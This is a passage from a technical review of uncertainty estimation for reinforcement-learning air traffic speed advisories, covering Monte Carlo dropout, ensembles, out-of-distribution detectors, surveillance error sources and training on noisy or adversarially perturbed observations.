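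Guo and colleagues do not say outright whether dropout was on during training. Brittain and colleagues list no dropout in D2MAV-A's architecture. Guo and colleagues write that they "added" masks to two of its layers, took the other network settings from the D2MAV-A paper, and trained the comparison policy without the module. This suggests that the masks were added after training, but the phrase "our trained DRL policy network with dropout" could mean either that the network was trained with dropout or that dropout was added afterward.

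If dropout was applied only after training, the Bayesian argument doesn't apply, and the spread measures how much the advice changes when a fifth of the units in two layers are removed. The spread may still be larger in unfamiliar traffic, but this needs testing. Training with dropout would not fully justify the Bayesian argument either, because the derivation assumes a fixed set of examples with correct answers, and PPO has neither the fixed set nor the correct answers. Dropout helped more aircraft get through the unseen layouts in the 2021 simulations, but that is not evidence that the spread measures uncertainty about the learned model.

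### Does the spread follow the data?

In a 2016 workshop paper subtitled "Bayes, Bootstrap and the Dangers of Dropout", Ian Osband objected that dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training minimises an average over the data, and copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the best parameters and the spread stay the same. Real uncertainty, however, ought to fall if the extra examples are new observations that match the old ones.

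Suppose 256 units contribute equally to a score, and dropout turns each one off independently with probability 0.2 and scales up the rest to keep the average score unchanged. The score's standard deviation is then 1/32 of its average, or about 3 per cent, regardless of the number of training episodes.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed drop probability causes this problem, and they let training choose the probability. Their training objective includes a term that pushes the probability towards 0.5 and weakens as the amount of data grows. In a test on data from a straight line with added noise, the learned probabilities were near 0.5 with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Osband and colleagues reply that learning the probability improves the approximation but does not guarantee how fast it improves or how close it comes to the exact answer.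 DODA, however, keeps the probability fixed at 0.2.

The proof matters less for a policy already in service, because training is over and the amount of data no longer changes. An operator needs the spread to be larger in the rare three-aircraft crossing than in the common two-aircraft one. A fixed drop probability allows this, because the spread also depends on the weights and the input. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and found a larger spread when they extended the curve past the last measurement.

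*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) found the opposite. They fitted a wavy curve with networks of two hidden layers and left a gap in the middle of the training data. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap, but the dropout spread stayed nearly constant. The dropout spread also stayed nearly constant on a two-dimensional problem where the network's errors inside the gap were large. These are small curve-fitting problems, and Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. But because the two results conflict, a developer cannot assume that dropout spread grows where training data is missing and has to check this on the policy in question.

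Dropout also faces a theoretical objection. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the statistical model instead of approximating the original one. On test problems with known exact answers, dropout's distribution gave the true model a probability of zero.

### Ensembles, value distributions and detectors

The spread in Djupskås and colleagues' experiments did widen in the gap once they combined dropout networks trained from several random starting points. This is close to a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. This is probably because the usual approximations explore one solution and its surroundings, while separately trained networks end up at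 different solutions. Dropout masks also start from one trained network, so they probably share this weakness.

Training time is a poor reason to avoid ensembles here, because five copies of D2MAV-A would take about a day to train on one workstation with the parallel version of BlueSky. However, separately trained policies may learn different conventions about who gives way. One might yield to traffic from the left and another to traffic from the right, so they would disagree at a crossing that both handle well. An ensemble of value functions, all estimating the future reward under the same policy, would avoid most of this problem. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement among value functions to detect unfamiliar situations. Networks can also agree by chance where they have no data. Osband and colleagues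 counter this by adding a different random, untrainable function to each network, so that only training data can make the predictions agree.

A distributional value estimate predicts the whole range of possible future rewards instead of the average. The width of that range reflects how much outcomes vary, not uncertainty about the learned model. Osband and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. After many flips, an observer is nearly certain that the chance of heads is one half but still can't predict the next flip. Similarly, a policy trained on thousands of examples of a crossing can still predict a wide range of rewards because intruders behave differently each time. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains several output heads that each predict a distribution, and uses the distance between those distributions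 to measure uncertainty about the learned model.

An out-of-distribution detector instead compares the current traffic with the training data and scores how unusual it is. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, with nine kinds of disturbance such as sensor noise, a stuck engine and late observations. Each disturbance lasted up to 334 time steps. The table gives the four detectors that ranked best. AUROC is the chance that a disturbed time step scores higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

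| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when 95% of disturbed steps are caught | Average delay before an alarm, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Rarity of the current state | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |

The delays come from separate alarm thresholds, which Mittag and colleagues set using undisturbed flights. The top-ranked detector was slow because its threshold was the highest score it had given on those flights. Late observations were among the hardest disturbances to detect. The best detector for them reached only 0.697, and catching 95 per cent of the disturbed steps meant flagging 85 per cent of the normal ones. This is a concern for air traffic, where late position reports are a realistic fault. But the lander is a single simple environment,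 and the ensemble in this test predicted the next state, not the best action. Mittag and colleagues did not test Monte Carlo dropout.

### Withholding the advice

Gal and Ghahramani suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. A speed-advice system could issue an advisory only if at least four in five dropout passes agree, and otherwise alert the controller. The alert is needed because an aircraft that gets no advice holds its speed, which may be the wrong choice.

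Five passes are too few for such a rule. If 10 per cent of all masks favour a different advisory, all five passes will still agree 59 per cent of the time. There is time for more passes, because D2MAV-A has 12 seconds between decisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) ran 100 passes through small networks in 32 milliseconds on a modest processor.

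False alarms add up quickly because the rule applies at every decision. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of decisions, independently of one another, 36 per cent of nine-minute manoeuvres will contain at least one false alarm. A controller handling 20 conflicts an hour would get about seven false alarms an hour. If the policy fails once in 6,700 conflicts, as in the earlier example, there would be about 2,400 false alarms for each real failure. Waiting for several flagged decisions in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but each extra decision leaves the controller 12 fewer seconds to act.

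Misses are dangerous mainly because of how people respond to alarms. Suppose a controller without alarms catches 99 of every 100 policy failures. If an alarm flags 95 of them and the controller resolves every flagged case, the controller must still catch at least four of the other five to do as well as before. A controller who has learned to treat silence as a sign of safety may catch fewer, in which case the alarm has made the sector less safe.

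Lütjens and colleagues avoid a hard threshold. Their simulated vehicle has to get past a pedestrian, and an ensemble with dropout predicts the probability of collision for each of 11 possible headings. The vehicle takes the heading with the lowest cost:

cost = 200 × variance of the predictions + 25 × average predicted probability + 2 × time to goal

If the predictions for one heading have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance term adds a penalty of 8, the same as an extra 32 percentage points of collision probability. The vehicle therefore gives unfamiliar pedestrians more room, and it had fewer collisions in new situations than a version that ignored uncertainty.

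Speed advice could work the same way if a network predicted the probability of losing separation under each of the three advisories. Acting cautiously would be harder, though, because an airliner that slows down may reduce its distance from the aircraft behind, whereas the vehicle can usually find a heading that leads away from the pedestrian. When the predictions for all three advisories are uncertain, even the best-ranked one may be unsafe, and the system still has to hand over to the controller.

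## Errors in the observed traffic, and treating both uncertainties together

Dropout and ensembles assume the reported traffic is correct. When an intruder's report is late, a hundred dropout passes can all produce "hold", because holding would be right if the intruder were at the reported position. A system can catch this kind of mistake only if it accounts for how wrong the reports can be.

### Where the errors come from

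Radar measures an aircraft's distance and direction from the antenna, and a given error in direction shifts the measured position more at long range. An error of 0.1 degree shifts it by 0.07 nautical miles for an aircraft 40 nautical miles away and by 0.35 for one 200 away. *Surveillance Accuracy Requirements in Support of Separation Services* (Thompson and Flavin, 2006) describes US rules that reflected this. Controllers could keep aircraft as little as 3 nautical miles apart only when the same antenna tracked both from less than 40 nautical miles away. Otherwise the minimum was 5. In en-route airspace, the 3-mile minimum also required both aircraft to be below 18,000 feet. The D2MAV-A experiments use a 3-mile minimum with the slow updates of en-route radar, although those rules required a larger separation for cruising airliners.

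ADS-B positions come from satellite signals, so range from the antenna no longer matters. US federal regulations (eCFR) limit the error in the broadcast position and speed. They also require an integrity bound of 0.2 nautical miles, a distance that an undetected position error may exceed only extremely rarely. In Europe, EASA's *CS ACNS.D.ADSB.110 Horizontal position and velocity data refresh rate* requires a new position at least once a second, and the accompanying rules cap the delay that the broadcasting equipment adds. *Total Cost of Ownership Optimization for Direct Air-to-Ground System Design* (2020), a communications paper, cites ADS-B position errors of a few hundred metres. It does not break these errors down, but an airliner covers about that distance during the permitted delay.

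According to *Impact of UAVs Equipped with ADS-B on the Civil Aviation Monitoring System* (2023), aircraft broadcast their position every half second, and some messages are lost when they overlap or the signal fades. The receiver doesn't need every message, but on air routes the gap between received positions should be 6 seconds or less 95 per cent of the time. After a long enough gap, the ground station deletes the track and treats the aircraft as having left the airspace. The aircraft would then drop out of D2MAV-A's input.

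| Source of error | Limit or assumed value | Effect for an aircraft at 450 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Radar update in the D2MAV-A studies | 12 s | position up to 1.5 nautical miles old |
| Gap between received ADS-B positions, en route | 6 s, 95% of the time | up to 0.75 nautical miles |
| ADS-B equipment delay, European limit | 1.5 s | up to 0.19 nautical miles |
| ADS-B position error, US limit | 0.05 nautical miles | 0.05 nautical miles |
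| ADS-B speed error, US limit | 10 m/s (19 knots) | 0.32 nautical miles per minute of prediction |

If software knows when each position was measured, it can remove much of the error caused by delay by projecting the position forward at the aircraft's reported speed. Speed error is harder to dismiss because its 19-knot limit is almost as large as the 20-knot slowdown in the earlier crossing example. Over the 13 minutes of that manoeuvre, an error that large adds up to 4.2 nautical miles, the entire gap the manoeuvre was meant to create. Actual speed errors are usually much smaller, but speed advice depends on predictions that extend far enough ahead for even a few knots to matter.

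### Random, persistent and shared errors

The pattern of errors and the time between measurements matter as well as the size of each error. Alford's *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance* summarises a European specification with separate requirements for ordinary position errors, runs of consecutive errors in the same direction, and occasional very large errors. For 5-mile separation, the specification also calls for a measurement interval of no more than 8 seconds, shorter than the 12 seconds in the D2MAV-A studies.

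A random error changes independently from one report to the next. If the error in one report has standard deviation σ, the error in the average of n reports has standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging nine reports cuts the standard deviation to a third. A bias is the same in every report, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Many real errors lie in between, because a distorted satellite signal can persist for minutes. These persistent errors matter more than their size suggests. In Alford's example of aircraft on parallel routes, errors in the same direction can invalidate the controller's predictions.

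Errors can also be shared between aircraft. For errors along one axis, with standard deviations σₒ for the ownship and σᵢ for the intruder and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their relative position is

σₒ² + σᵢ² − 2ρσₒσᵢ

If both standard deviations are 0.1 nautical miles, the relative error has a standard deviation of 0.14 nautical miles when the errors are independent and 0.045 when ρ is 0.9. This is why Thompson and Flavin expect larger errors in measured separation when two different radars track the aircraft. A display that combines several radars can switch from one to another without the controller knowing, so errors may suddenly stop cancelling.

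Position errors shared by two aircraft cancel out in the measured distance between them, but not in every input of D2MAV-A. Suppose one aircraft flies east and the other north towards the same crossing, and a satellite fault shifts both reported positions 1 nautical mile east. The reported distance between them is still correct, but the eastbound aircraft appears 1 nautical mile closer to the crossing than it is. The northbound one appears at the right distance but to one side of its route. A policy that compares the two distances to the crossing may therefore slow the wrong aircraft. The US research organisation MITRE compared the effects of combined satellite-navigation faults on nearby aircraft with the errors of modern radar. It judged certain integrity levels adequate for 3-mile separation, even in a reasonable worst case, but its study doesn't cover how a learned policy reacts to such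 faults.

Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, studied how position and speed errors affect a conventional, hand-written conflict detector for drones. The detector assumes both aircraft will keep their current velocities, and reports a conflict if they would come within 50 metres of each other in less than 15 seconds. When the aircraft were actually 15 seconds from breaching that distance, the detector reported a conflict less than half the time. In about half the samples, the errors made the breach appear too far ahead to report, and in some others they made it appear that there would be no breach.

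Random position errors can also bias the predicted miss distance. A distance cannot be negative, so when two aircraft are on an exact collision course, any sideways error makes the predicted miss distance larger than its true value of zero. If the relative sideways error has standard deviation σ, the predicted miss distance averages 0.8σ.

Rahman and colleagues point out that a detector gets another chance to find a conflict with every update. If it has a 45 per cent chance of success at each independent attempt, it misses all five of five attempts only 5 per cent of the time. When an error persists between updates, later attempts largely repeat the first result. Their figures probably also understate the effect of errors in the drones' positions. They intend 95 per cent of positions to fall within 30 metres of the truth, but the standard deviation they use, 6.127 metres along each axis,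 puts 95 per cent within 15 metres.

### Five disturbed copies and a vote

The other half of DODA is execution-time data augmentation. The technique comes from image recognition, where a program classifies several cropped, flipped or rotated copies of a picture and combines the answers. Guo and colleagues instead make five slightly different copies of the traffic data. D2MAV-A's inputs are normalised, meaning that each number has been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Copy j is

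ŝⱼ = clip(s + ε, 0, 1), with ε drawn evenly from −0.1 to 0.1

where s is the normalised input and "clip" moves anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 1 down to 1. The policy gives one advisory for each copy, and the aircraft receives the advisory with the most votes. The formula doesn't make clear whether every input gets its own random ε, but this is the natural reading, since a single shared value would raise or lower all distances and speeds together.

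A disturbance of ±0.1 changes each input by up to a tenth of the range it was scaled over. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Brittain and colleagues give those ranges. If a distance is scaled over 100 nautical miles, ±0.1 is ±10 nautical miles, more than three times the separation minimum. A speed scaled over 200 knots would change by up to 20 knots, and a heading scaled over 360 degrees by up to 36 degrees. The speed disturbance would be close to the ADS-B limit, but the distance disturbance would be several times the 1.5 nautical miles an airliner covers between radar updates. A distance disturbance of 1.5 nautical miles would require a scale of only 15 nautical miles, which is too short for a manoeuvre that starts almost 100 nautical miles before the crossing.

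Clipping also introduces an error at short distances. On the 100-mile scale, an intruder 3 nautical miles away appears at distance zero in 35 per cent of copies and as far as 13 nautical miles away in others. The average is 4.2 nautical miles, so a close intruder appears, on average, farther away than it is.

Independent disturbances can also produce physically impossible traffic. If two aircraft are each 10 nautical miles from a right-angle crossing, they are 14.1 nautical miles apart. One copy might put them 2 and 3 nautical miles from the crossing but 22 apart, although aircraft at those distances can't be more than 5 apart. Real sensor errors wouldn't normally produce such contradictions, because the system calculates all three distances from the same two positions. The policy has never trained on such inputs, so the disturbance meant to address state uncertainty can increase model uncertainty.

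All five copies are centred on the reported state, so their vote gives no information about the direction of the report's error. Suppose the policy advises slowing down when an intruder is less than 40 nautical miles away and holding speed otherwise, and the reported distance is 41 nautical miles. If only this distance is disturbed, each copy has a 45 per cent chance of falling below 40, and the vote chooses "decelerate" 41 per cent of the time. That helps if the intruder is really at 39 nautical miles. Because the module receives the same input if the intruder is really at 41, it causes an unnecessary slowdown just as often in that case.

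Voting might also help because a network can give strange advice for one input and sensible advice for nearly all the inputs around it. Most disturbed copies of that input then get sensible advice, which wins the vote. This benefit doesn't depend on sensor error, and it would be most useful in unfamiliar traffic, where strange advice is most likely.

### Twenty-five passes for one advisory

To deal with both uncertainties, Guo and colleagues place the dropout procedure inside the vote. At each decision, the combined module does the following for every aircraft:

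1. It makes five disturbed copies of the input.
2. It runs five dropout passes on each copy.
3. It draws one of the five resulting advisories for each copy.
4. It gives the aircraft the advisory that most of the five copies produced.

This takes 25 passes, but the module would behave the same on average with only five, because a draw from five passes has the same odds as a single pass.

Suppose each copy produces "decelerate" with probability 0.6 and "hold" with probability 0.4. The vote returns "decelerate" when at least three of five copies do:

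10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

So the aircraft is told to slow down about 68 per cent of the time. If the odds are the same at the next decision, the advice will change 43 per cent of the time, which would be hard for a pilot or controller to carry out. The 2021 paper doesn't report how often the advice changed. Counting all 25 advisories instead of drawing five would raise the 68 per cent to about 85 per cent.

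With three possible advisories, the vote can also tie, and the paper gives no rule for breaking ties. If the probabilities are 0.6 for "decelerate" and 0.2 for each of the others, "decelerate" wins outright 68 per cent of the time and ties for first another 17 per cent. Many programs break ties by taking the first option listed, which in the paper is "decelerate". That rule would raise its share of wins to 86 per cent and make aircraft slow down more often whenever the votes are badly split. An independent team would need to know the rule to reproduce the results.

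### What happened on the unseen layouts

Guo and colleagues call the training layout A and the three unseen ones B, C and D. The score is the number of aircraft that leave the sector without a loss of separation, averaged over 50 simulations. The paper doesn't state the maximum, but it is almost certainly 30, because Brittain and colleagues used 30 aircraft per episode and the best scores in the 2021 paper are exactly 30.00.

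| Layout | Policy alone | With augmentation | With dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Without the module, the policy performed much worse on new layouts. On layout B, Brittain and colleagues had reported scores of 30 for a policy trained there and 10.36 for random advice. The policy trained on A scored 24.60, so an average of 5.40 aircraft per simulation lost separation. Using both halves of the module reduced the average number of aircraft losing separation from 5.40 to 2.40 on B, from 4.31 to 0.19 on C, and from 6.52 to 4.95 on D.

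The combined module beat the policy alone on every layout, which supports the paper's main claim. But the case for combining the two halves is weak. Augmentation alone did better than the combination on B, C and D, and dropout alone did better on C and D. Averaged over the three layouts, augmentation scored 27.98, dropout 27.80 and the combination 27.49. Guo and colleagues report no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but nothing in the table suggests that adding dropout to augmentation helps.

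The algorithm's use of dropout may explain this. Dropout makes each copy's advisory more random, which makes the vote less reliable. If each copy has an 80 per cent chance of giving the right advice without dropout, the vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If dropout lowers that chance to 70 per cent, the vote is right 84 per cent of the time. More passes per copy would not fix this, because the module would still draw only one advisory from each copy's passes.

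The gain from dropout alone is harder to explain, because that version gives each aircraft advice from a single random pass. Perhaps random advice helps two aircraft that would otherwise keep making the same choice, or the module may have changed how often aircraft slowed down. A useful control would have left dropout off and randomly changed the policy's advisories as often as dropout did. If that control also raised the score, the improvement would have little to do with measuring model uncertainty.

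Five of the twelve average scores (27.21, 29.93, 29.81, 25.69 and 25.05) also can't be averages over 50 simulations. Each simulation gives a whole number of aircraft, so an average over 50 must be a multiple of 0.02. The number of simulations may have varied, or the table may contain errors. The discrepancy doesn't overturn the large differences from the policy alone, but it is another reason not to rely on the small differences between versions of the module.

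### Denser and lighter traffic

In the main experiment, aircraft entered each route 3 to 6 minutes apart. Guo and colleagues also tested intervals of 2.6 to 3 minutes and of 6 to 10 minutes, again without retraining. They compared only the combined module with the policy alone.

| Layout | Dense: policy alone | Dense: with both | Light: policy alone | Light: with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22.60 | 26.40 | 27.40 | 27.83 |
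| C | 18.80 | 29.20 | 28.00 | 30.00 |
| D | 20.87 | 24.40 | 26.17 | 26.80 |

The module helped most in the cases where the policy performed worst on its own. In dense traffic on C, it cut the number of aircraft losing separation from 11.20 to 0.80 per simulation. In light traffic on B and D, where there was less to improve, the number fell by only about a sixth. Guo and colleagues also attribute the larger gains in dense traffic to the policy's poor performance there.

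Layout mattered more than density once the module was running. On C, it lost at most 0.80 aircraft per simulation at any density. On B, it lost 2.40 at the normal density and 2.17 in light traffic, where the average interval was 8 minutes instead of 4.5. Crowding therefore explains few of the remaining failures on B. More likely, some crossings there need advice that the policy never learned and that small changes to its input don't produce.

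The averages 27.83, 20.87 and 26.17 cannot come from 50 whole numbers. All twelve averages are consistent with 30 simulations, so this experiment may have used 30.

Even the improved results are far from what an operational system would need. On D, in light traffic, about one aircraft in nine still lost separation. The earlier safety calculation allowed roughly one failure in 6,700 conflicts, even with a vigilant controller. Aircraft are also removed after a loss of separation, so they cannot get into a second conflict. This makes every score look better than it should, probably most of all for the policy alone, which has the most aircraft removed.

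The experiment barely tests how the module handles sensor errors. BlueSky supplies the aircraft states, and Guo and colleagues describe no errors in them other than the disturbances the module itself adds. The experiment mainly measures how well a policy trained on one layout transfers to others. Augmentation helped with that transfer, perhaps by outvoting isolated strange advice, but this does not show that it would help with a late report or a biased radar.

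Separating the two effects would take four tests, with exact and corrupted reports for both familiar and unfamiliar layouts. Testing the familiar layout with exact reports would show how much the module worsens performance when nothing is wrong. Guo and colleagues give no scores for layout A with the module running. Testing the familiar layout with corrupted reports would isolate the module's benefit against state uncertainty. The corruption should include delays, lasting offsets and missing aircraft, because small independent disturbances like the module's own would, alone, make the test too easy.

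### What a principled combination would need

DODA's nested structure is a sensible starting point. A network may be reliable when the intruder is at 39 nautical miles but not at 41, so the module has to check the network's uncertainty at each possible intruder position. The module's weaknesses are in how it chooses those positions and how it uses the results.

Instead of five arbitrary disturbances, the system could maintain a belief, a probability distribution over the true state of the traffic given all the reports so far. At each update, it first moves the previous belief forward in time and then corrects it with the new report:

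b(s) ∝ p(o | s) ∫ p(s | s′) b′(s′) ds′

Here b′ is the previous belief, p(s | s′) is the probability that traffic moves from s′ to s, and p(o | s) is the probability of receiving report o if the true state is s. Suppose an intruder is forecast to be 20 nautical miles from the crossing, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but is reported at 21, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If both errors are normally distributed and independent, the updated estimate is 20.2, with a standard deviation of 0.36. It is closer to the forecast because the forecast is more accurate than the report.

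Samples from this belief would describe possible traffic, with consistent distances and errors of realistic size, but their quality depends on the error model. If the model treats a lasting 1-mile offset as independent noise, the belief will narrow around a wrong position. The system therefore has to estimate the offset, or an unknown delay, as well.

A belief would also keep an intruder in the calculation after it stops reporting. If its speed is uncertain by 10 knots, five minutes without a report add 0.83 nautical miles to the uncertainty in its position along the route. *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* (2008) handles this kind of problem by enlarging the avoidance radius around each aircraft as its position becomes less certain. Conflict-free traffic can then quickly develop many conflicts, even if every aircraft flies exactly as planned. A system that relies on speed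 changes would need to leave extra space between aircraft before a positioning failure, since there may be too little time to create it afterwards.

The system should also keep the two uncertainties apart. Let Pⱼ be the share of passes that choose "decelerate" for possible state j, and let P̄ be the average of these shares. The total variance in the choice splits exactly into two parts:

P̄(1 − P̄) = average of Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) + average of (Pⱼ − P̄)²

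The first part is disagreement between passes for the same state, and the second is disagreement between states. Suppose that for every state, three passes in five choose "decelerate". Then P̄ is 0.6, the total is 0.24, and all of it comes from the model. If instead all passes choose "decelerate" for three of five states and none do for the other two, the total is again 0.24, but all of it comes from not knowing the state. A more accurate position report could resolve the disagreement in the second case but not in the first, where the system may have to hand over to a controller.

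DODA already produces the 25 advisories needed for this calculation, but loses the distinction between the two parts when it draws and votes. The parts could be read as model and state uncertainty only if the passes reflected uncertainty about the network, for example by using a tested ensemble, and the states were drawn from a realistic belief. With only five passes per state, random variation between passes would also exaggerate how much the advisories differ between states.

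A majority vote has a further weakness, which is that it ignores how bad each mistake would be. Suppose there are five equally probable states. In four of them, every advisory is safe, and the policy would hold speed. In the fifth, holding leads to a loss of separation with probability 0.5, while slowing down reduces that to 0.1. The vote is four to one for "hold". Using D2MAV-A's penalties of 1 for a loss of separation and 0.001 for a speed change, and leaving out its smaller penalty for flying close together, the expected costs are

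hold: 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1

decelerate: 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.001 = 0.021

Slowing down is clearly the better choice. In general, the rule would average the penalty for each of the three advisories over the possible states and networks, then choose the advisory with the lowest average.

This rule needs an estimate of the risk under each advisory, which D2MAV-A doesn't provide. Someone would have to train a network to predict these risks and check that losses of separation occur about as often as predicted. DODA would then lose its main advantage, which is that it needs no training. The rule must also allow for later decisions. Waiting 12 seconds for a better report does little harm 13 minutes before a crossing, but closer to the crossing it may remove the last chance to resolve the conflict by changing speed alone.

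A simpler option is to keep a conventional rule and aim for a wider gap. Rahman and colleagues compared two hand-written methods of avoiding a conflict between drones. One makes the smallest change of velocity that avoids the predicted breach, which leaves almost no margin for error in the reported positions. The other pushes the drones apart along the line between them at their predicted closest approach. In simulations with position and speed errors and one message in five missing, the second method prevented more losses of separation and left larger gaps. The difference was greatest when the drones approached each other slowly.

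Airliners that change only their speed need time to build that reserve. Suppose the error in the predicted closest distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 nautical miles. To keep the chance of passing closer than 3 nautical miles near one in 740, the aircraft must aim to pass 4.5 nautical miles apart. In the right-angle crossing with a 20-knot slowdown, the manoeuvre then takes 19 minutes instead of 13. With a standard deviation of 0.1 nautical miles, it takes 14 minutes. A margin based on the current belief would require the longer manoeuvre only when the data are poor, rather than on every flight, as a fixed margin large enough for poor data would.

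## Training the policy on corrupted observations

A policy can also learn how much margin to leave if its training includes errors in the reported traffic. The simulator stores each aircraft's true position, so developers can give the policy a false position while calculating the reward from the true one.

Suppose the policy receives a report of an intruder at 41 nautical miles in many training episodes, and the true distance is sometimes 38 and sometimes 44. Holding speed works in some of these episodes and leads to a loss of separation in others. Training pushes the policy towards the advice with the best average reward over the true positions that produced that report. This has the same effect as averaging penalties over a belief, without calculating the belief. The averages are right only if the training errors resemble those in service. D2MAV-A would also gain less from this training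 than a policy with a memory, because its input contains only the latest report. It can't average several reports or detect that one intruder's reports are always late.

### Random noise

Developers often add random noise when they train drones for real flight. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds 2 per cent noise to position measurements and 5 per cent noise to the simulated drone's movements, and varies the drone's mass by up to 10 per cent.

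*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and TU Delft, tested whether training with such noise helps drones stay apart. One policy was trained on exact positions and another on positions with Gaussian noise (normally distributed random errors). Both could change a drone's speed and heading. The benchmark was Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), the hand-written method described earlier that pushes two drones apart. MVP is a fair benchmark because *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, 2024) found that it handled position errors better than methods based on velocity obstacles, which rule out velocities that lead to a breach.

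The abstract reports consistently fewer losses of separation with reinforcement learning than with MVP, and describes the difference in losses between the two learned policies as "minor". Most of the advantage over MVP therefore seems to come from learning to resolve conflicts, and little from training with noise. One possible reason is that MVP depends on a conflict detector, which position errors can mislead, while a learned policy has no fixed detection threshold and can react earlier.

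Random errors may also be too easy a test to reveal a difference between the two policies, because the effects of the errors partly cancel over successive decisions whether or not the policy was trained on noisy observations.

The policies mostly resolved conflicts by changing speed and staying on course, although they were free to turn. This is encouraging for speed advice, at least for drones.

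### Spoofing and the worst combination of errors

Controllers can check an airliner's broadcast position against radar, but small drones have fewer independent checks. They rely on Remote ID, in which each drone broadcasts the position that its own satellite receiver calculates. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) cite errors of 10 to 60 metres in streets where buildings block or reflect the signals. They also want the policy to withstand spoofing, in which an attacker transmits fake satellite signals to make the receiver calculate a false position. Field demonstrations of spoofing have had success rates of 5 to 40 per cent. A spoofed drone uses the false position itself and broadcasts it to every drone nearby.

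The simulated drones are modelled on Amazon's MK30 and fly two routes, each about 10 kilometres long, that cross and later merge. Every second, the policy outputs an instruction for a drone to slow down by 5 knots (2.6 metres per second), hold its speed or speed up by 5 knots. Its input covers up to five intruders within 500 metres of the drone. A pass within 100 metres counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

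Changing speed is a much stronger control for these drones than for airliners. Suppose two drones cruising at 20 metres per second are due at a right-angle crossing at the same moment. When they come within 500 metres of each other, they are about 18 seconds from the crossing. If one then slows as hard as the simulator allows and the other holds its speed, they pass about 180 metres apart.

Navigation errors can be nearly as large as that gap. Zongo and colleagues allow errors of up to 60 metres in each position coordinate, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Since both drones' positions can be wrong, two drones 200 metres apart along one axis may appear anywhere from 80 to 320 metres apart.

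Random noise almost never produces the worst combination of these errors. Six drones, each with two position coordinates, a speed and a heading, give 24 numbers. If every error is at its limit and its sign is random, the chance that all 24 signs are the worst ones is about 1 in 17 million. If all 24 numbers matter equally, random signs typically change the predicted reward by only about a fifth as much as the worst signs do. Zongo and colleagues therefore calculate the worst combination instead of relying on random noise.

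### Calculating the false report

In the model, the policy receives a false report Ξ with probability R, the corruption level, and the true state S otherwise. Each number in Ξ must be within a limit κᵢ of its true value. The "adversary" that chooses Ξ is a formula rather than a second trained network. It is designed to minimize V(Ξ), the network's estimate of future reward.

Write δᵢ for the error added to the i-th number and gᵢ for the slope of V with respect to that number. For small errors,

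V(S + δ) ≈ V(S) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, with −κᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ κᵢ

Each term of the sum depends on only one error, so the adversary can minimize the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, the lowest value comes from δᵢ = −κᵢ, and if gᵢ is negative, from δᵢ = +κᵢ. Together these give

Ξ = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

and the predicted drop in value is Σᵢ κᵢ|gᵢ|. For example, suppose V rises by 0.001 for each metre an intruder moves east and falls by 0.002 for each metre it moves north. The adversary reports that intruder 60 metres too far west and 60 metres too far north, and the predicted value drops by 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. One calculation of the slopes gives the whole false report, so this is much cheaper than training a second network to find attacks.

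The formula relies on V being nearly linear over the range of the errors. Zongo and colleagues prove that the approximation error is at most (L/2) Σᵢ κᵢ², where L limits how quickly the slope of V can change. Halving all the error limits cuts this bound to a quarter. But the limit for each position coordinate is 60 metres, which is large when the NMAC penalty begins at 100 metres. If the slope can change by 0.01 per metre over a distance of 100 metres, L is 0.0001, and the bound for the twelve position coordinates alone is 2.2, more than twice the penalty for one second within the NMAC distance. The proof also assumes that the slope changes smoothly, but the network contains LeakyReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. The formula may still find damaging reports, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are close to the worst possible at this scale.

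### A frozen teacher and two penalties

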